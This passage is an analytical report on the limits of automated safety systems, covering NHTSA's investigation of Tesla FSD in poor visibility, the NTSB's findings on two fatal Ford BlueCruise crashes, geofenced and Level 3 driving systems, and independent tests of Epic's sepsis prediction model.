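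Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Lambert pointed to high-resolution radars that were already available, and Musk did not reply to that point. Lambert adds that such radar is now common, so the argument from availability is weaker for cars Tesla builds today than for those it built in 2021.

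Musk's argument is also about safety averaged over all driving. False echoes might well make radar do more harm than good on a clear day, but in a dust cloud an echo may be the only sign of the car ahead. Radar can also provide a check on the cameras, since a strong echo from road that looks empty suggests that the cameras are missing something. After Tesla removed the radar, the detector had to find the cameras' failures without that check.

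### The crashes NHTSA reviewed

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, which Notebookcheck lists. In November 2023, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. Two Model 3s hit other cars, one in Nipton, California, in January 2024 and one in Red Mills, Virginia, that March. A crash in Collinsville, Ohio, in May 2024 caused a minor injury.

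NHTSA changed its description of the suspected defect during the investigation. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency described it as a failure of "engineering controls to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026, the agency described it as the degradation detector's failure to detect that the cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. The new description concerns monitoring more than the choice of sensors, so Tesla might be able to satisfy the agency by improving the detector, without adding radar.

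When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on March 18, 2026, it counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it had reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave an alert only immediately before impact, too late to be useful unless the car was moving very slowly. The agency also found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is good at detecting vehicles, so these are the crashes in which it would most plausibly have helped. A person reflects radio waves much more weakly, so it is less clear that radar would have saved the pedestrian in Rimrock.

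Tesla reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. The timing suggests that the review of this crash prompted the update, though NHTSA doesn't draw that conclusion. Companies had to report most such crashes within one or five days of learning of them, and NHTSA opened a separate audit of Tesla because many of its reports arrived months after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. If that fault also delayed the Rimrock report, it may have delayed work on the detector too.

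Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, though not necessarily prevented them. Even by Tesla's own estimate, the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labeling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The nine crashes are good evidence that the detector can fail. But a crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven, so the count is poor evidence of whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than an unaided driver.

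On the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 vehicles. It said it was concerned about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", and it added six more incidents. An engineering analysis involves deeper technical testing and comparison with other makers, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, and NHTSA usually finishes one within 18 months. On that schedule, NHTSA would decide by about September 2027.

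### The July 2026 information request

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which breaks the warning into the same steps as the calculation above. Tesla must give the time from when fog or dust first comes into view until the system recognizes it, and from then until the system decides whether to keep driving. It must also give the time from detection to any alert, and from the alert until the system hands over control. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognize at all. With these times, the agency could work out at what speeds a warning comes early enough.

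NHTSA also asks Tesla about the conditions in which FSD was tested. Tesla must report how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. If it has no such measurements, it must supply comparable test data or, if it has none, explain how and why it expects performance to differ from clear weather. The agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were used to train and test two versions of the detector, and how many correct and false alarms each version produced. It asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms and whether the detector then missed more real problems.

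In one request, NHTSA asks for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to design changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek argues that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects hazards that cameras miss. The title makes this plausible, but the document is not public, and it could equally be one engineer's argument that colleagues tested and rejected.

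The agency also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away from the screen can hear a chime but can't see a message, so the change probably made the alert easier to miss. Tesla may have had a safety reason. For example, frequent false alarms may have taught drivers to ignore the chime. NHTSA wants any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond.

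NHTSA then lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and requires Tesla to say whether each is accurate and whether it implies "a higher level of capability or automation than the system currently has". Several concern the weather. Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and that the system "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla does state in a website footnote that drivers must supervise the system and that it does not make the car autonomous. But a company that tells customers its system works in a whiteout gives them little reason to switch it off in fog, which leaves the detector as the main safeguard.

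Other statements on the list concern drivers' attention. A driver asked whether the latest version of FSD allowed texting, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video in which a driver makes espresso, leans the seat back until the wheel is out of reach and talks of taking a nap. If a driver absorbed in a phone takes 4.5 seconds to react instead of 2.5, the stopping distance at 70 mph rises from 160 to about 220 meters, and the warning has to come 7 seconds ahead. Musk's reply is not evidence that Tesla relaxed the software's driver monitoring. The agency has asked about the monitoring separately, requesting each version of Tesla's strategy for keeping drivers engaged in poor visibility and the reason for each change. It has also requested a list of the activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on.

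### Tesla's answer

Most of Tesla's answer is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own cars and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. A later response was entirely confidential, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Details of how a detector works may be legitimate trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a driver should not know how many seconds of warning to expect.

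Tesla publicly argues that the driver is responsible, as it did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to a Newsday article on a separate FSD investigation, the company has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. This defense has some merit in fog, which a driver can see as well as a camera can. It is weaker for glare, because the sun can blind a camera while a visor shades the driver's eyes. Electrek also describes condensation between a camera's lens and its cover, which the driver cannot see from the seat. In all these cases, the driver does not know what the cameras are missing. NHTSA concluded from the reports of the nine crashes that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to intervene.

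On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability for its cameras. According to NHTSA's summary of the claim, this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The agency has asked Tesla for the tests behind the claim and the software versions that include the capability. Even if it works as described, it addresses only glare. Thick fog and dust scatter the light from a car ahead before it reaches the lens, and more sensitive processing can recover only part of what is lost.

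Tesla claims more broadly that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. Even an accurate overall average would not show whether FSD is safe in fog, because a system can be safer than people on most days and still fail in the few conditions its cameras handle badly.

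Tesla had until August 12, 2026, to answer the July request. It asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 items, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to September 23. They include "Radar Saves Us", the crash details and the changes made to reduce false alarms. Answers to the questions about warning times, the softened alert and the marketing statements were still due in August. No answers appear to have become public since. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths, based on partly redacted federal records. Nothing published so far connects those crashes to poor visibility.

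### Commercial incentives and engineering decisions

Tesla has strong commercial reasons to want FSD to work everywhere. In April 2024, Musk told investors that anyone who doubted Tesla would "solve autonomy" should not own its shares (Fortune, 2024). Two years later, the company was spending heavily on self-driving cars, robots and AI chips. Its first-quarter operating expenses rose 37% from a year earlier to $3.78 billion, and its operating margin was 4.2%, according to Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up* (2026). Tesla has advertised FSD at $99 a month, and drivers would have less reason to keep paying if it often refused to drive into low sun on the way to work.

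These visible incentives fit some of Tesla's decisions better than others. They can't directly explain the removal of radar, which came three years before Musk's remark to investors. Removing radar would have saved money on every car, but Musk gave a technical reason, and his messages suggest he believed it. According to Electrek, Tesla engineers reportedly warned him that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, and he overruled them. If so, Tesla knew of the risk when it chose to rely on cameras alone, though it might have judged radar's false alarms to be more dangerous.

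Tesla's marketing is easier to connect to sales. It encouraged people to use FSD in conditions where NHTSA now doubts that the detector works, but it is not evidence that marketing or sales staff influenced the detector's design.

Tesla's records of its decision to soften the alert could provide the most evidence about commercial pressure. Tesla made the change in 2024, after the Rimrock crash but possibly before it had reported the crash. If its tests showed that drivers responded just as quickly to a silent yellow message, or that most of the chimes had been false alarms, this was an ordinary engineering decision. If Tesla ran no such tests and its emails discuss complaints from subscribers, those emails would be direct evidence that it put customers' convenience ahead of a warning.

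## Ford BlueCruise and driving limited to mapped highways

Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system allows hands-free driving only on highways that Ford has mapped and approved, the kind of road limit that Tesla left out of Autopilot. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on such highways, and three people died. The road limit worked as Ford intended in both crashes, but it did not address speed, stopped cars or the driver's attention.

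*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026, report HIR-26-02) is the fullest public account of Ford BlueCruise.

### What the car checks before it engages

Like Autopilot, BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control. It has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode. Before engaging either, the software checks that lane markings are visible on both sides and that the car is centered between them. A camera on the steering column must show the driver looking at the road ahead, and the driver must be applying some turning force to the wheel.

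Hands-free mode also requires the driver to have a subscription and the car to be in what Ford calls a Blue Zone. This is a stretch of highway that has ramps instead of intersections, is covered by the car's detailed map data, and has lanes and curves within set dimensions. In this mode, the driver can let go of the wheel at speeds up to 80 mph.

If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car changes to hands-required mode and keeps steering. This mode is not limited to mapped highways and works at speeds up to 113 mph. It monitors the driver's hands and gaze, and first warns the driver after 15 seconds without force on the wheel. Drivers can use it without a subscription on most roads that have suitable lane markings.

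Ford's geofence limits where drivers may let go of the wheel, but the car can steer itself in many other places. Drivers might still be able to use hands-required BlueCruise on a rural road like the one in the Key Largo crash. The NTSB praised the geofence because it doesn't depend on drivers obeying a manual, but warned that they might use the hands-required mode in "more challenging and potentially unsuitable conditions".

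### Permitted speeds and proven speeds

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Stationary vehicles are those that the sensors have never registered as moving, which includes a car that broke down before the Ford arrived but not one that brakes to a halt in view of the sensors. The owner's manual said that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph cutoff.

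Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, is a backup. According to the manual, it can respond to vehicles at any speed the car can reach, but it brakes only when the combined camera and radar data reach the highest of six confidence levels. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems to reach that level when a car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

The public tests that the Mach-E passed did not cover such speeds either. The NTSB examined the tests that NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the European rating program Euro NCAP used when Ford built these cars.

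| Speed | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | Fastest US test of automatic braking for a stopped car |
| 45 mph | Fastest US test of the collision warning for a stopped car |
| 50 mph | Fastest European test with a stopped car |
| 65 mph | Cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above this speed |
| 72.4 mph | Philadelphia crash |
| 74.7 mph | San Antonio crash |
| 80 mph | Top speed in hands-free mode |
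| 113 mph | Top speed in hands-required mode |

The speed limit on the highway in San Antonio was 70 mph, so even a driver driving at the limit would have been going too fast for the cruise control to slow for a stopped car.

Ford set the cutoff because of false alarms. At high speed, a car has to recognize obstacles from far away, and at that distance it is more likely to mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle and brake suddenly for no reason. Ford said it believed the rest of the industry weighed these risks in a similar way.

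This is a good reason to limit the braking, but it doesn't explain why hands-free driving continues up to 80 mph. Ford could have ended it at 65 mph, where the cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles. That would have had drawbacks too, because a car held to 65 mph might obstruct faster traffic, and many drivers would switch the system off. Ford instead relied on drivers to watch for stopped cars, without telling them in the manual that the cruise control wouldn't respond to them at highway speed.

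Drivers could reduce their protection further by switching off emergency braking while still using BlueCruise, although emergency braking came back on the next time they started the car. BlueCruise did not require Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to posted limits, and drivers could set that feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. Hands-free mode also remained available in highway work zones unless lanes closed or became too narrow.

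### Two crashes on mapped highways

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E was traveling in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where a Honda CR-V had stopped. Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

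The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. With the reaction time and braking rate used in the FSD example above, a car at that speed needs about 580 feet to stop, so an attentive driver had enough room to stop. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Ford's driver, who showed no sign of intoxication, was following directions on the car's center screen to a charging station.

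The NTSB named the driver's distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation, as the probable cause. Contributing factors were the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda, and where the Honda had stopped.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was traveling through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the posted speed limit had been lowered from 55 to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

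The Ford's driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14–0.19 grams per deciliter, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and was probably using a phone. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction due to overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Speeding and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limit feature with BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

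Two seconds before impact, the Ford's sensors were tracking another car that had swerved around the Elantra. They registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence level of 0, while emergency braking requires a level of 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds.

On the same assumptions, the Ford needed about 540 feet to stop at 71 mph but would have needed only about 280 feet at 45 mph. The curve in the road allowed a clear view of at least 524 feet. The speed-limit feature was evidently off, because even its loosest setting would have held the car to 65 mph.

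In the work zone, the car's map data still gave the permanent speed limit of 55 mph instead of the temporary one. Road crews had moved and narrowed the lanes, but the lanes still met Ford's requirements for a Blue Zone, so hands-free mode stayed available.

Both Fords were running the first version of BlueCruise, the latest available for them at the time. The board concluded that the crashes would have happened even with an updated version, according to CBT News.

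### How brief glances reset the distraction timer

BlueCruise treats a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. It then shows a message, usually with a chime. If the driver doesn't look back at the road, the alerts escalate, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops. However, any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds normally restarts the five-second count.

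The driver in San Antonio received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the center screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, followed by glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The system classified the driver as attentive because no single glance at the screen came close to the time limit.

A brief glance is often not enough to notice a hazard. In a laboratory experiment that the NTSB cites, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) briefly showed people driving scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. The viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Drivers on a nearly empty highway at night are in a similar position because they don't expect a stopped car.

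Euro NCAP requires a stricter timer for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14–20 of the last 30 seconds, so this rule would have required a warning. That warning might not have prevented the crash, because the driver had looked away again after each of the two earlier alerts.

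In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver as watching the road for all of the last five seconds. The NTSB found that the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in the same line of sight. Ford also did not design it to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Even so, the board considered Ford's combination of a camera and steering-wheel sensing better than relying on the steering wheel alone, as Autopilot did in the crashes described earlier.

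### Ford's reply

In a statement to CarPro, Ford said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is largely accurate in a narrow sense, since investigators found no mechanical defect in either car and the driving system mostly worked as Ford had designed it to. However, one recording module saved no data from the San Antonio crash, and investigators could not determine why.

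The board criticized the design, listing several "implementation deficiencies" that included the option to switch off emergency braking, the loose speed settings and hands-free driving in work zones with reduced limits. NHTSA decides whether any of this amounts to a safety defect. It had three BlueCruise investigations pending when the board issued its findings, according to Shepardson. CBT News reported that the agency had upgraded its probe to an engineering analysis in January 2025.

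Ford also told CarPro that alcohol was a key factor "in these incidents". That was true of the Ford's driver in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio it could apply only to the driver of the stopped Honda. That driver's impairment may explain why the Honda was stopped in the road, but not why the Ford's driver failed to see it. Shepardson quotes a more careful statement from Ford, which refers to an impaired Mach-E driver in one of the two crashes.

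### Missing US standards and the 2026 recommendations

The United States has no performance standards for partial automation or for the driver monitoring it depends on, and the Department of Transportation's policies on automated vehicles cover only Levels 3 to 5. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rate partial automation, and both rated BlueCruise favorably against its competitors, but their ratings do not assess how the cruise control performs.

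A new federal standard for emergency braking will address part of the problem. From September 2029, most new cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if the car in San Antonio had braked at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. That would have reduced the estimated probability of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

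Crash reporting is another weak point. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Its cars did not automatically report airbag deployments. Ford submitted 35 Level 2 crash reports to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, while Tesla, whose cars do report many crashes automatically, submitted 2,439, so the totals can't show which company's system is safer. A company that doesn't hear about crashes has less evidence about whether its limits are too loose.

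The board issued six recommendations.

| Number | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including joint use of safety systems, designs that keep drivers engaged, measures against misuse, and top speeds based on what a system can handle |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify their maker of reportable crashes |
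| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to record when the system was available or in use, along with its alerts and faults |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from objects in front of it, and gives timely alerts |
| H-26-5 | Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in new cars |
| H-26-6 | Ford | Require emergency braking during BlueCruise in new cars, and tighten the speed settings to suit the system and the road |

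The board did not ask Ford to lower the 80 mph cap or to restrict hands-required mode to mapped roads. Its requests to Ford also cover only new vehicles, not the 2.5 million in which the company had already installed BlueCruise.

In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford and NHTSA to reply within 90 days. Ford had said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", and NHTSA had said it would review them. No formal reply from either appears to have become public by early December.

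### Super Cruise and Drive Pilot

General Motors has greatly expanded the roads where drivers can use Super Cruise, a hands-free system that predates BlueCruise and is also limited to mapped roads. In 2022, GM announced that it would roughly double the mapped network to 400,000 miles and include highways without a divider, according to the transportation reporter Hawkins. AP News' *GM is nearly doubling the road miles* (2024) reported that GM added about 350,000 more miles two years later, including two-lane roads between towns. GM said the system was ready for some roads with intersections and crossing traffic, the hazard in the 2016 Autopilot crash that first led the NTSB to ask for road limits.

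GM both sells Super Cruise and decides which roads go on its map, and no US performance standard specifies what the system must do on those roads. Drivers and regulators can know that the system is geofenced, but not how well the roads inside the geofence match the tested conditions. GM may have tested Super Cruise thoroughly on each new kind of road, and a longer list of roads is not evidence of danger.

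Mercedes-Benz set much narrower limits for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that went on sale in the United States in late 2023. Drivers could look away from the road while it was on. The maker bears legal liability while a Level 3 system is driving, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). But Autohaus' *Ford Blue Cruise* notes that in Germany, Ford's customers remain liable even with their hands off the wheel.

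In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. It also needed another vehicle to follow, and drivers had to take over within 10 seconds if asked, according to EVMagz. These conditions avoid most of what made the San Antonio case difficult. In slow traffic, the sensors have usually already detected the vehicle ahead moving.

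Mercedes later raised the system's speed limit in Germany to 95 km/h (59 mph). But in January 2026, Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported that the company had temporarily dropped the system. EVMagz, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, attributes the decision to high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. US customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year for a system they could rarely use.

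Other makers reached similar conclusions. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in the 7 Series and that Stellantis shelved its own in 2025, citing cost, limited consumer interest and the complexity of validation. A maker that takes responsibility for the driving has a strong reason to test thoroughly before widening the system's operating limits, and the expense of that testing can make the product unprofitable.

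Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot in the US version of the new S-Class with what it calls a Level 2++ system, WardsAuto reported. The new system only assists the driver, who must again watch the road. Mercedes is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. GM plans to release an eyes-off version of Super Cruise in 2028 for certain mapped roads, according to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today*.

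### Evidence of commercial pressure

Ford has a financial incentive to make hands-free driving as widely available as possible. After a three-month trial, customers pay $49.99 a month, $495 a year or $2,495 for a lifetime license, according to Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. The number of BlueCruise vehicles Ford put on the road rose 80% in 2025, to more than half a million. GM, which has a similar incentive, ended 2025 with more than 620,000 Super Cruise subscribers, InsideEVs reported, though many were on free trials.

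The strongest evidence about organizational pressure at Ford is the NTSB's report. It documents an engineering trade-off between false alarms and missed obstacles, but it contains no internal message or testimony connecting BlueCruise's limits to sales.

Subscriptions might help explain why hands-free mode runs up to 80 mph and continues through work zones, because customers get more from a system they can use for a whole trip. They don't explain well why hands-required mode, which needs no subscription, has much looser limits. The geofence also suggests that commercial pressure isn't the whole explanation, since Ford can't sell hands-free driving on roads it leaves off the map.

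Ford has nevertheless kept adding highways where drivers can use BlueCruise. The system began on a limited number of highways in 2021. By March 2026, Ford put its coverage at 97% of US and Canadian highways without intersections or traffic signals, CBT News reported. In July, Ford was planning a large increase in coverage for owners of 2024 F-150 pickups, according to *Ford is Planning Huge BlueCruise Update for Some F-150 Drivers* (Conway, 2026).

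Most of this growth has been on the type of highway Ford designed the hands-free mode for. Hands-free towing, which Ford now allows with the 2027 F-150, is a larger change. A heavy trailer can increase stopping distance, which makes a late response to a stationary vehicle more dangerous. Ford may have tested for this, but restricting the mode to mapped highways cannot protect against it, because the road is the same with or without a trailer.

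## The Epic sepsis alert, adopted before independent testing

Epic Systems lets each hospital decide which wards and patients its sepsis alert covers and what score triggers a warning, whereas Ford itself decides which highways its hands-free system will accept. Epic makes the electronic health records that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals switched the alert on before anyone had published a large independent test of it. University of Michigan researchers published one in 2021 and found that the alert had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

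### What the alert predicts

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes, and no single test is enough to diagnose it.

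The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The factors include age, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

A hospital that uses Epic's records needs no new equipment to run the sepsis alert, because the software calculates the score, typically every 15 or 20 minutes, from data that staff already enter. The hospital picks which units use the model, what score triggers an alert and which staff see it. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan's hospital chose 6.

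A small early test gave mixed results. University of Colorado Health licensed the model in 2017, and *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) examined 8,206 hospitalizations at its five hospitals. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. The model's AUC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used. However, Epic's score reached the alert threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had first taken blood to measure lactate. Doctors often order that test when they suspect sepsis, so many of the alerts would have come after doctors already suspected it.

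### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) studied 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the record met the federal surveillance criteria for sepsis, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code along with measured signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

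The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's own fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The study's counts at a threshold of 6 work out as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 33% and specificity 83%. The positive predictive value was 12%, or about seven false alerts for every correct one. If staff reassessed a patient each time the score passed 6, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours. A clinician told MedCity News (2021) that Epic's sepsis warnings had appeared two or three times a day and had caused "moral distress" among nurses, who wondered whether they were failing the patient.

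A correct alert is of little use if staff have already begun treatment. Wong, Otles and colleagues therefore counted the septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset, and found 183, or 7% of all septic patients. The model did not flag 1,709 septic patients, and about 40% of them, or roughly 680, also went without timely antibiotics. In all, treatment was late for around 870 patients, and the model flagged about one in five of them.

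### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic objected first to the threshold. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a low value suits a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", while a higher one would spare attending physicians and nurses some false alarms. It told Tech Brew (2021) that the study's scenario lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment. It also cited the 183 patients as evidence of the model's benefit, since clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

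The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and was the one Michigan's hospital used, though different users may well need different thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed even more septic patients than the 67% missed at 6. The choice of 6 can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. Epic's point about the 183 patients is fair, although staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of them.

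The disagreement over what counts as sepsis matters more. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, adding that billing codes alone are imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

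The two AUCs therefore measure performance on different tasks. Epic's figure describes how well the model identified sepsis that staff had recognized and billed for. A hospital that wants an early warning needs to know how well the model identifies patients before they meet the criteria for sepsis, which Epic's figure did not measure. Using the model for this new task took a hospital outside the tested conditions, even if the patients and software stayed the same.

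Epic also told Becker's that deaths from sepsis fell by 22% at Prisma Health in South Carolina and by 7% at Yale after they adopted the model. Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes. Another study by Burgin and colleagues found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

Comparisons of death rates before and after a launch are hard to interpret. Dutta and colleagues discuss one that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. They warn that a hospital paying more attention to sepsis also finds milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if the alert prevents no deaths. Still, an inaccurate alert might help if it comes with a better routine for treating sepsis, a possibility the Michigan study did not test.

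### When the patients change

Michigan Medicine is a large academic center with many very sick patients, so its result might not hold elsewhere. A later study of nine hospitals found that the model's performance varied. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

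Where sepsis is more common, each alert should be more likely to be correct, provided the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it just as well. On a cancer ward, however, many patients without sepsis also have abnormal blood counts, fevers and a fast pulse, so the model distinguishes the two groups less accurately.

The mix of patients can also change within one hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts surged when the pandemic began. Singh warned that even well-resourced hospitals have "a limit to the capacity to respond to model-driven alerts". The AUC would not have revealed the surge, since other research found that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19.

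Hospitals also used a second Epic model, the Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient's condition will become critical. More than 100 US hospitals had it, and many used it to help make decisions about Covid-19 patients before anyone had independently tested it on such patients. Singh and colleagues at Michigan then evaluated it on 392 Covid-19 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.79. The index identified small groups of patients at very high and very low risk fairly well, but its sensitivity was too low for a dependable early warning.

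### How a model can learn from doctors' suspicions

Doctors who suspect sepsis act before the diagnosis is certain, and the model reads their orders from the patient's record. Suppose a doctor notices at 10:00 that a patient looks unwell and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:15, the antibiotic order raises the model's score above the alert threshold. At 10:55, new laboratory results show organ failure, and the patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis. A researcher who later compares the alert time with the onset time will credit the model with 40 minutes of warning, although the alert gave the doctor no new information.

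Researchers call this *label leakage*, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. The first version of Epic's model was especially prone to it because Epic had trained it to predict when clinicians intervened and had included antibiotics as an input.

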